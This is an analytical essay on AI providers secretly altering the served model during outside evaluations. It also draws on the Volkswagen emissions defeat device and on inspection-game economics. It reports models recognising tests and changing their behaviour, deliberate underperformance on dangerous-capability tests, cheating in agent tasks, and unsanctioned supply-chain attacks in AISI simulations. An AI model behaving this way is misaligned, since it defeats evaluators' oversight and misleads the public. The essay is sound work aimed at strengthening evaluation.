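# When an AI company runs the endpoint on which its own model is evaluated

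## What the provider can see and change during an evaluation

An evaluation of an AI model consists of questions or tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a rule for scoring its responses. Buyers use the results to choose between models, and companies and governments use them to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Developers test their own models, and outside organizations test them too. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models for dangerous abilities, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, publishes puzzles and games meant to measure general reasoning.

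Outside evaluators rarely have their own copy of the model they are testing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest large language models, which are the numbers that make up the model. Instead, they offer an endpoint, a network address where customers send questions and receive answers. Most outside evaluators also use an endpoint. The company running it (the provider) is usually the company that made the model, so the test runs on equipment belonging to a party with a stake in the result.

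The served system consists of the model's weights, hidden instructions, filters, routing, sampling settings and tools, all of which shape the endpoint's answers. Endpoint manipulation is a concealed change that the provider makes to the served system because an evaluation is under way.

### One question, there and back

Suppose an evaluator has written 500 questions to measure how often a model helps with requests it should refuse. The provider learns a good deal before it receives the first question. If the model is unreleased, the two sides have to agree on dates and usually on the subject of the test, and the provider sets up the account. If the model is on sale, the evaluator can sign up like anyone else, but still has to give a name, an email address and payment details.

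Software on the evaluator's computer then puts the question into a request, along with the name of the model, the evaluator's chosen settings and a secret key that identifies the account. Encryption prevents anyone who intercepts the request from reading it, but the provider can read all of it because its server must decrypt the request to answer it.

When a request arrives, a gateway program checks the account, counts the usage for billing, and can record the time and network address. A single question reveals little, but five hundred in an hour, each starting a new conversation and many using the same template, don't look like a person typing, though they may look like a business running a batch job. The provider is well placed to distinguish an evaluation from a batch job because it knows its normal traffic, which the evaluator does not. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment research blog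 that outside evaluators generally cannot see evidence from real use because user conversations are private.

The gateway sends the request to a machine running a particular version of the model. The evaluator requests a model by name, and the provider decides what that name refers to at that moment. Before the model reads the question, the provider's software may add its own instructions and run the text through a classifier, a program that sorts requests into acceptable and suspect. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, lists the layers the company uses against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection.

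By this point the provider also has the content of the question. Many test questions are public, so the provider can recognise them with a simple comparison. Others stand out because ordinary users seldom ask them. Providers already routinely use automated systems to read traffic, for reasons unrelated to evaluators. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, says that this monitoring covers all external use in which Astra operates tools.

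The same system card describes treatment that depends on the account. The model can apply a stricter boundary for refusals to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it applies other rules to users believed to be under 18. OpenAI presents both as protections, and neither is evidence that evaluators get special treatment. But they show that a provider can deliberately make one model answer differently for different accounts, using systems it already runs.

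The model then generates its answer piece by piece, choosing among likely continuations according to the sampling settings. A filter may block or replace the answer. The evaluator receives only text and a few lines of data, which may include a version label. The provider's software also writes that label, so it is not independent proof of which model answered.

The provider can alter every part of this chain.

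| Part of the served system | Ordinary purpose | What a concealed change could do to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Spreads requests over machines and versions | Send the evaluator's account to another model |
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | Put a more careful or more capable version in place of the public one |
| Hidden instructions | Set rules, tone and context | Make the model refuse more, try harder or hold back |
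| Filters | Block misuse | Stop harmful requests that would get through for ordinary users |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Balance cost, speed and quality | Buy better answers with more computation |
| Tools and memory | Let the model search, run code and keep notes | Raise scores on long tasks |

The provider can make some changes much more easily than others. Applying a stricter filter to one account may take a line of configuration, while using a second set of weights requires training, computers to run it on, and staff who know about it.

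### Why honesty may not be the provider's best move

An arrangement is incentive-compatible when each party does best for itself by acting honestly. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, for example, the first gains nothing from an uneven cut. An evaluation through the provider's endpoint may lack this property. The provider gains from a good result, often knows when the test is on, and controls what the evaluator receives, while the evaluator sees the same kind of text whether or not the provider has changed anything. Any restraint has to come from the risk of exposure, contracts, the law, or the conscience of the employees who would have to make the changes.

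Whether a company wants its model to score high depends on the test. A company selling a programming model wants a high score for programming, but it could prefer a low score on a test of hacking ability if a high one might delay the release.

ARC Prize's published testing policy shows how an evaluator can restrain providers from outside. ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to retain the test questions, and it builds personal and contractual relationships with the laboratories. If it finds that someone has manipulated results, it may remove those results from its leaderboard, announce this publicly and ban the offender, permanently if necessary. Commercial endpoints must also earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for the verified leaderboard, on the reasoning that a company with that many paying customers is under pressure to sell a model that works in general and not just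 on the benchmark.

These rules do not fully prevent endpoint manipulation. A promise not to store questions does not stop the provider from reading them as they arrive, which it must do to answer them. Customer pressure discourages a company from selling everyone a model overfitted to the test, but it does little to stop the company from serving the evaluator a special version, because customers never use that version. The threat of exclusion only deters a provider that expects ARC Prize to find out.

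### How much the layer around the weights can matter

A disclosed case from September 2026 suggests that factors other than a model's weights can have more than a marginal effect on its evaluation result. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's collection of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. To run a model through them, the evaluator needs a harness, a program that shows the model the state of the game, collects its next move and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use.

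On 3 September, ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

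Those two headline figures come from different reasoning effort settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter run reached 96.7%, far above the Standard harness results at any setting.

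OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, while investigating the poor scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

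The evaluator itself ran both harnesses on Astra and labels the results separately, so none of this was manipulation. Long games also tend to produce a large effect, because memory matters far more in them than in a test of single questions. But both scores are listed under the name "GPT-6 Astra", so a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which harness produced it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison without the caveat. People overlooked the difference in harness even though it was public, and if a provider concealed such a change, readers would have no public information to check.

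### Other reasons why a test and ordinary use differ

Evaluators and providers sometimes agree to test a system that differs from the public one. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers switched off. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never did this and that GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 6.3% of its runs, whereas Astra's rate was 29.2%. With safeguards again disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*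 (2026).

Such tests show what a model might do if its safeguards failed. They mislead only readers who think the 29.2% describes the product on sale. Both parties know that the tested model differs from the product, and the evaluator publishes the difference, so the tests lack the concealment that defines endpoint manipulation.

Providers also change their systems for ordinary reasons, which causes unintended drift. They update filters, point a model's name at a newer version, move traffic to other machines, or make mistakes. The Astra system card says that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and so may differ from the launch values. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's results on the HealthBench benchmark because the earlier run was misconfigured. An evaluator who gets different answers on Monday and Friday, and has ruled out random variation,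 may well have found a change in the served system, but cannot tell from the answers why it was made. Even unintended drift can spoil a result, because findings about last month's system may not apply to the current one.

Training on the test questions also inflates a score. The questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data, deliberately or accidentally, and the model later answers partly from memory. The evaluator and customers then use the same model, but the score overstates how well it would do on fresh questions. Testing through an endpoint adds to this risk because every private question passes through the provider's machines. ARC Prize calls its main test set "Semi-Private" for that reason. It admits that some leakage is possible, watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

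A model can also recognise a test without the provider's help, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls eval awareness. If the model adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the evaluator wants, the test may overstate or understate how often the model will misbehave in real use. More capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look staged, so the next generation of models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to the last.

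Models can do worse in safety tests than in real use, which few people would guess. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the difference at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether a model heeds warnings during a programming task. The model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed the true purpose, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought they were being tested on resistance to malicious planted instructions, presumably because the warning then looked like one of those instructions.

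An experiment supports that reading. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were under evaluation, performance did not change significantly, but it moved substantially when they named a purpose, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect ones. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the experiment covered only six models. There is also some evidence of the more familiar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative.

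A model's awareness that it is being evaluated is a property of the model, and it would persist if the evaluator ran the weights on its own computer. Endpoint manipulation is something the company's staff do, and they can do it even when the model is unaware of the evaluation. An evaluator therefore needs more realistic tests to guard against the model's awareness, and some check on the served system to guard against manipulation by the provider.

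Endpoint manipulation and deliberate underperformance by a model can overlap. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a model might underperform on tests of dangerous abilities by its own choice or because humans instructed it to. If a provider adds a hidden instruction to underperform for the length of an evaluation, that is endpoint manipulation, even though the model does the underperforming. If the provider trains the same behaviour into the weights months earlier, the definition does not strictly cover it, because nothing in the served system changes when the evaluation begins, though this is no more honest than adding the instruction.

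### Who supplies the parts of a defeat device

Ferrara's preprint *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) borrows the term "defeat device" from vehicle-emissions law, where it is familiar from the Volkswagen case, for AI systems that behave differently under test. A defeat device must detect the test, secretly change its behaviour based on that detection, and as a result perform differently in the test than in use. The difference must favour the system on the test's stated criterion, which may reward a low score, as when a model passes a safety review by appearing unable to do something dangerous.

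All three elements must be present. The definition therefore excludes a filter that openly refuses a harmful request, because it conceals nothing, and a model that merely does worse on unfamiliar material, because nothing has detected a test. It also excludes AISI's tests without classifiers and ARC Prize's second harness, because the evaluator declared the difference in both cases.

Ferrara's definition covers more than endpoint manipulation. It is based on observable behaviour regardless of intent, so it includes training on benchmark questions and models that have learned to treat tests differently without anyone deliberately training them to. In those cases, the model itself detects the test and switches its behaviour, whereas in endpoint manipulation the provider handles the detection and the switch. Ferrara lists metadata as a possible trigger, meaning signals outside the content of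 the question, such as the endpoint that received it. An account name would also work. If the evaluator has announced a start date, the provider hardly needs to detect the test.

The swap causes a gap between results on the test and results in ordinary use, and this gap is the part an outsider might be able to observe. Observing it requires both sets of results, but an evaluator who works only through a declared account has only the test results.

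## Working out whether manipulation would pay

A provider that can recognise an evaluation and change what the evaluator receives still has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile. That depends on how much it would gain from a better-looking result, how likely the manipulation is to be exposed, and how much it would lose if that happened. Outsiders don't know these amounts for any real company, but the calculation that combines them is simple, and it shows which of them an evaluator can influence.

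### What the provider could gain

The most familiar motive is a higher capability score. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation* that leaderboard performance directly affects market position, investment and regulatory attention. To raise its score, a provider can improve the system it serves during the test by adding reasoning time or tools, or by using an unreleased version of the weights. This is cheap because a test has few questions. If an ordinary answer costs 2 cents to produce and the provider spends $2 on each of an evaluator's 500 questions, the deception costs only $990 more than honest service. Spending $2 on every customer's answers as well would multiply the provider's costs by a hundred.

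A provider that wants a cleaner safety record makes the system more cautious, perhaps by putting a stricter filter on the evaluator's account or adding an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The system will then probably refuse some harmless requests too. An evaluator who includes harmless requests that sound alarming may notice that the system is overcautious, but not that other users get different treatment.

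Sometimes the provider wants a low score. Suppose a company must add expensive safeguards, or delay a release, once a model passes 50% on a test of hacking ability. If the model would score 53% without manipulation, it has to lose only four points to fall below the threshold. If it would score 30%, the company has no reason to cheat, and if it would score 90%, it would have to fail so many tasks that the result would look odd beside its programming scores. The temptation is therefore greatest when the model would score just above the threshold. The company could lower the score by adding a hidden instruction to hold back, reducing the model's reasoning allowance, or using a filter to block some of the harder tasks.

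The provider can also save money by serving customers a cheaper system than the one the evaluator tested. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) describe this as moral hazard, the economist's term for when one party can lower quality unseen at another's expense. Customers pay a fixed price per token (a word or piece of a word), but only the provider knows which model produced it. In *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) list several ways to cut costs: replacing a large model with a smaller one from the same family, storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision, or reducing its reasoning effort. A provider with this motive would serve the advertised model only to the evaluator. The saving grows with use. At a billion answers a month, cutting the cost of each answer by one cent saves $10 million a month.

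### The honesty condition

Let G be the net gain from manipulation, after the cost of carrying it out. With probability p someone exposes it, and the provider then suffers a penalty F, which includes fines, lost customers and any part of the gain it has to give back. On average, manipulating brings in G − pF more than honesty does. The provider therefore has no financial reason to manipulate when

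p × F ≥ G.

In an invented example, a company would gain $50 million by manipulating an evaluation. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the penalty must be at least $2.5 billion to offset that gain, because 2% of $2.5 billion is $50 million. If the chance is 40%, $125 million is enough. Better detection can therefore make manipulation unprofitable without a penalty larger than any court or customer is likely to impose.

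*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms-control treaties, assuming that a state caught cheating doesn't keep the gain. The state does best by complying if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is the gain from an undetected violation and b is the loss from a detected one. If the provider in the example likewise had to give up its $50 million when caught, the further loss needed to deter it would be $2.45 billion at a 2% chance of detection and $75 million at 40%.

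The probability p is the chance that the evaluator notices a discrepancy, someone establishes that the change was deliberate, and a penalty follows. If an evaluator has a 50% chance of spotting a discrepancy, a 20% chance of then showing that it wasn't ordinary drift, and a 20% chance that anyone acts on the finding, p is 2%. The chance of spotting a discrepancy depends mainly on how many answers the provider has to alter and how many the evaluator can check.

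The entry *law, public enforcement of* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) explains that a higher fine can offset a lower chance of detection, keeping deterrence constant. A risk-averse company dislikes the gamble itself, so it might stay honest even when the expected fine pF is somewhat below the gain G. But a company can't pay more than it has, and no penalty deters if p is zero.

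In at least one setting, p can be close to zero for anyone who sees only the provider's output. In *self-consistency*, a model attempts a problem several times and the answers are combined, and a provider may charge for every attempt. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that the provider can generate more attempts than it needs and reorder them so that each seems necessary under the agreed stopping rule. The reported sequence has the same statistical properties as an honest one, so no statistical audit can reliably expose the overcharging. This result concerns billing, not test scores, but it shows that some cheating can't be reliably detected however much data the endpoint returns.

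### Inspectors whom the provider can recognise

Game theorists have studied related problems since the early 1960s, originally for arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may want to violate. Inspectors can rarely check everything, so the problem is to find a pattern of checks that makes compliance the better choice for the other party.

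Avenhaus illustrates the idea with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare if the chance of an inspection times the fine is at least the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would need to check one passenger in twenty. The real Munich figures roughly satisfied this formula, and under the model, fines should have covered the inspectors' wages. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. Similarly, when an evaluator uses a declared account, the company can recognise every request as the evaluator's before responding.

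An inspector who catches every violation that coincides with a visit still has trouble if the inspected party can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Suppose there is one inspection for four quarters, the inspected party wants to cheat once, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating successfully. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth.

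If the inspector commits to this schedule, the other side behaves legally until the inspection and can then cheat without risk. The inspection has a 60% chance of coming before the final quarter, which leaves time to cheat. A single announced evaluation before release is worse, because the provider knows from the start that no later period will be inspected.

Comparing an endpoint to an inspected factory understates the evaluator's difficulty. A provider can serve the evaluator one system and everyone else another at the same moment, whereas a factory can't easily build forbidden weapons in a room while showing the inspector that same room without them. Surprise evaluations therefore help only if the provider can't tell which requests are the evaluator's. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered the related problem that the inspected party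 may tamper with the collection from which the inspector draws a sample.

Economists who study auditing also consider the cost of checking. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a firm that knows its own income and an investor who can learn it only if someone pays for an audit. Townsend finds that for the firm to have no reason to misreport, the payment must be a fixed amount whenever there is no audit. Otherwise, the firm would report whatever income made its payment smallest. An audit follows only when the firm claims that its income is too low to pay the fixed amount, much as bankruptcy proceedings follow a default on a loan. Townsend also shows that random audits can be better for both sides than audits fixed by rule.

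By the same reasoning, evaluators should concentrate their checks on results that greatly benefit the provider, such as a dangerous-capability score just below a threshold. But Townsend assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error. An endpoint evaluation is closer to the case in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989), where everyone can see the result but one party can fake it at a cost. For a broad class of faking costs, the best contract that removes the reason to fake has a flat part and a part that rises less than one-for-one with the result, which reduces the gain from exaggerating. An evaluator could similarly reduce G, without improving detection, by letting less depend on any single score.

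### The most profitable cheat may be a small one

The honesty condition treats manipulation as a yes-or-no choice, but a provider can also decide how much to manipulate. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee et al., 2026) models that decision as a game between an agent and a monitor. The agent secretly deploys an altered model and collects a reward for each answer until the monitor raises the alarm and stops the deployment. The monitor reads the answers one after another and tries to tell whether they come from the advertised model. It wants to stop a cheating agent quickly while keeping the chance of ever accusing an honest one below a chosen level, α.

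The more the two models' answers differ, the sooner the alarm comes. The *KL divergence* measures this difference as the average evidence that one answer gives against the claim that the advertised model wrote it. With the best possible test, and for small α, the number of answers the monitor needs is about log(1/α) divided by the KL divergence. At α = 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so the monitor would detect an alteration with a divergence of 0.01 per answer after roughly 300 answers, and one with a divergence of 0.001 after roughly 3,000.

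The agent's total reward is the reward per answer times the number of answers before the alarm. It does best with the alteration that earns the most reward per unit of divergence. Harris and colleagues prove that ordinary fine-tuning can produce the model with this alteration, because a common training method rewards a model for doing a task well and penalises it for drifting from the original. The game determines how strong that penalty should be.

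The experiment involved a provider that charges by length and so wants longer answers. The agent (the provider) and the monitor started from the same open model, and each separately trained a version that writes longer continuations of the prompt "Once upon a time". The agent deployed its version, and the monitor used its own as a guess at the agent's altered model. The table compares the test based on this guess with a generic test that covers several possible alterations and an ideal test that uses the agent's actual model. The margin is the improvement the agent needs before altering the model becomes worthwhile.

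| Model and margin | Monitor's test: answers before alarm (false alarms) | Generic test | Ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.08 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 6.61 (6%) | 20.36 (20%) | 2.49 (4%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 5.31 (1%) | 9.47 (15%) | 1.89 (3%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 4.40 (3%) | 6.23 (9%) | 1.75 (4%) |

The figures are averages over 100 samples. A monitor that knew only the original model and the provider's motive caught the cheat within seven answers on average, even though the provider had trained its model with detection in mind. This looks encouraging for evaluators, but the monitor had the original model's weights and could calculate how likely that model was to produce each answer, which evaluators of closed models can't do. The provider also served the same altered model throughout. If it had recognised the monitor and sent it only the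 original model's answers, the divergence in the monitor's sample would have been zero, and no number of answers would have revealed the cheat.

The theory also assumes that the agent receives a negative reward for honest service. Without that assumption the conclusion reverses, as Harris and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The agent can then serve the original model and collect rewards forever, because the monitor will probably never stop it. A provider with a profitable honest business therefore has much more to lose from an alarm than one that can make money only by cheating.

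### When the developer knows more than the evaluator

Truong and colleagues study a different weakness, which would exist even if every provider served exactly the model it advertised. They assume a large set of tasks that matter to society. The evaluator knows some of these tasks and the developer knows others, including some the evaluator has never thought of. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them, and the developer then decides which abilities to build into its model.

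If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of test tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best model for society if the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. Drawing one task at random from a private list works better, because the developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator is aware of and has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up. The loss to society depends on how far the developer's guess about the test differs from what matters, so an evaluator can benefit if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

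This advantage wears off as the developer sees more tasks. A single task gives a noisy score, so evaluators prefer to use many, but each one they reveal helps the developer learn what the evaluator tends to ask. The upper limit on the harm grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed and N is the total number that exist. With 400 tasks and 10 revealed per round, this fraction is 9% after four rounds and 50% after forty. In simulations built from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with an evaluator aware of 90 out of 400 tasks, the harm kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator never looked for gaps in its coverage. If the evaluator regularly found and filled gaps, the harm peaked and then declined. Publishing everything and updating rarely was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues say it is the default for many benchmarks.

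Keeping the questions private makes it harder for a provider to prepare for a test in advance. But a provider that recognises the evaluator's account can still send the questions to a different system, so the evaluator also has to hide its identity.

### What happens when the evaluation is voluntary

In a voluntary arrangement, each term that restrains the provider is likely to be weaker. With no set penalty, F depends on how customers, investors and journalists react, and the provider may reasonably expect only a week of bad press. An evaluator can threaten exclusion, as ARC Prize does, but losing a place on a leaderboard costs far less than the sums in the example above.

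Exposure is less likely because evaluators may depend on the companies they test. An organisation that needs early access to a company's next model has a reason not to accuse that company on ambiguous evidence, which is usually all it will have at first. Suppose an evaluator's methods would detect manipulation 40% of the time, but it would publish only a quarter of the cases it found. The chance of exposure, p, is then 10%, and the penalty needed to deter manipulation worth $50 million rises from $125 million to $500 million.

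If the evaluator proposes a more intrusive check or asks awkward questions, the provider can also cite security, cost or a full schedule and withdraw before anyone has proof of manipulation. It then suffers only the embarrassment of withdrawing, which may be small if its competitors never agreed to an evaluation.

### Would a large laboratory take the risk?

A common and fairly strong objection is that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be foolish to risk its reputation for a few points on a test. If exposure would cut the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, the company would lose $5 billion, twice the penalty needed to make manipulation unprofitable in the example, even with a 2% chance of detection. The company may also face lawsuits from customers or investors who relied on the false result.

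Repeated dealings strengthen the objection, because a company that expects to do business for years has future profits to protect. Cao and colleagues show how a customer can exploit this. Their customer first sends a batch of questions to every provider, then gives most of the work to the best performer, and drops it if its average value falls below roughly that of the runner-up. Near the end, the customer sends some questions whose answers nobody checks, to reward providers for having behaved earlier. Under these rules, honesty during the trial is approximately each provider's best strategy. Afterwards, the winner only needs to match the second-best offer and can keep the difference. They prove that no such scheme can guarantee the customer the full value of the best provider. The customer's power also comes from being able to judge every answer and switch providers, whereas a safety evaluator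 who must assess one particular model can't replace it with a competitor's.

Employees may be a stronger restraint than customers. If each person who knows about a manipulation has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is about 2% with two people and 40% with fifty. To cancel the expected $50 million gain, the penalty for exposure would have to be about $2.5 billion with two people but only about $125 million with fifty. Colleagues' decisions aren't independent, since they share managers, loyalties and often company stock, and whistleblower protection would change the 1%. Still, the calculation suggests that secretly training a second model for evaluators is much riskier than having two engineers change a filter setting, because more people would know.

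The gain from manipulation can also grow with the size of the company, so a large company isn't necessarily deterred. If a good result raises the value of the $500 billion company by 0.2%, the gain is $1 billion. With a 2% chance of detection, exposure would have to destroy more than $50 billion, a tenth of the company's value, for manipulation to lose money on average. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests despite being a large company with a valuable reputation. The person deciding may also be a manager whose promotion depends on a launch, and who may receive much of the benefit personally while shareholders bear most of the loss.

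Arms-control officials have raised a similar objection, complaining that analysts always assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating. Doing the same calculation for a laboratory is not an accusation, and a laboratory that is sure it would never benefit from cheating should be able to give its values of p and F.

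The objection is most convincing for a blatant swap that many people know about and that has no plausible innocent explanation. It is much weaker for a slightly stricter filter on one account, which a company could later describe as a routine safety measure or a configuration error.

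## Cases in which the test saw something users did not

Volkswagen is the best-documented example, because it admitted in a criminal case that its product performed differently under test. The evidence about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is more mixed. Internal documents indicate that Meta cleaned up search results it expected regulators to check, but the company denies that this was misleading. Meta also entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking, under a label that hinted at the difference. Researchers studying social media have worked with data that didn't match what users saw, or with a platform that changed during the study, but the evidence doesn't establish that anyone meant to mislead them.

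### Volkswagen's diesel engines

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and, for California, another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Both agencies rely on laboratory tests in which the car follows a set pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a machine that holds it in place while its wheels turn. The FTP-75 test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and imitates an 11-mile city trip with frequent stops. Because these patterns are public, an independent laboratory can repeat a test fairly, but a manufacturer also knows exactly what the test looks like.

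In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen used this knowledge. They analysed the software of the engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel injection and exhaust treatment. The code that detected tests was called the "acoustic condition", as though it controlled engine noise.

The code treated the car as under test until something ruled that out. When the engine started, the code checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, but the permitted ranges were so wide that ordinary drives easily fell within them too. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. It stored up to seven pairs of curves, each marking the shortest and longest distance that a car on a particular test could have covered by any given second. The code switched to the normal driving mode once the car's distance was outside the limits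 of every pair, or if too much time had passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator, or if the engine had turned too many times.

Later versions of the software had ten profiles. Three were looser, and one of those was loose enough to fit ten known tests, so it would also have fitted many real trips. For these three, the software also checked the steering wheel. Nobody steers a car on a dynamometer, so the software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second.

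In normal driving mode, the emission controls did much less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen used the software because, according to its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, supervisors had realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American limits for 2007 and attract enough buyers. In the larger engines, the software injected less of the urea solution that cleans the exhaust, so the cars could have a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

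Contag and colleagues point out that if such a detector mistakes an ordinary trip for a test, the car merely runs cleanly for a while, whereas mistaking a test for an ordinary trip could expose the scheme. But in 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. So they made the cars start in normal mode and activated the steering-wheel check. An AI provider that recognises an evaluator's account avoids mistaking ordinary use for a test.

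Researchers discovered the discrepancy by testing the cars on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them along five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third exceeded the limit only on hilly rural roads. Yet the two worst cars had met the limit in CARB's laboratory. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, one of these two averaged 0.26 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, about sixteen times its laboratory result of 0.016. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

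These measurements showed a large gap but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014, and the EPA issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015. In the intervening eighteen months, CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software, and the company gave the regulators false explanations and supposed technical fixes. In 2014 it presented a software update as an improvement to the cars, but the update also made the test detection more precise. An AI evaluator who finds a similar gap should also expect plausible explanations and a quick patch.

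Volkswagen could not remove the evidence from cars that people already owned. Contag and colleagues obtained copies of the software from Volkswagen's own portal for repair shops and from forums where car enthusiasts trade it. They examined 926 versions and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them, covering eight years and more than a dozen models. They also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X. UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017) explains that this car ran its emission controls fully only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly the length of many tests. Outsiders can't examine the code that routes requests on an AI provider's server in the same way, because it never leaves the company and an engineer can delete it in minutes.

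The case also weakens the argument that employees will expose a manipulation. Engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. When other engineers used a document to explain the software to two supervisors in 2012, both supervisors told them to destroy the document. If fifty insiders each had an independent 1% chance of going public every year, a secret would have only about a 1% chance of lasting nine years. Volkswagen's scheme lasted about that long, from its design in 2006 to the EPA's notice in 2015. Employees raised their concerns with managers who had approved the scheme.

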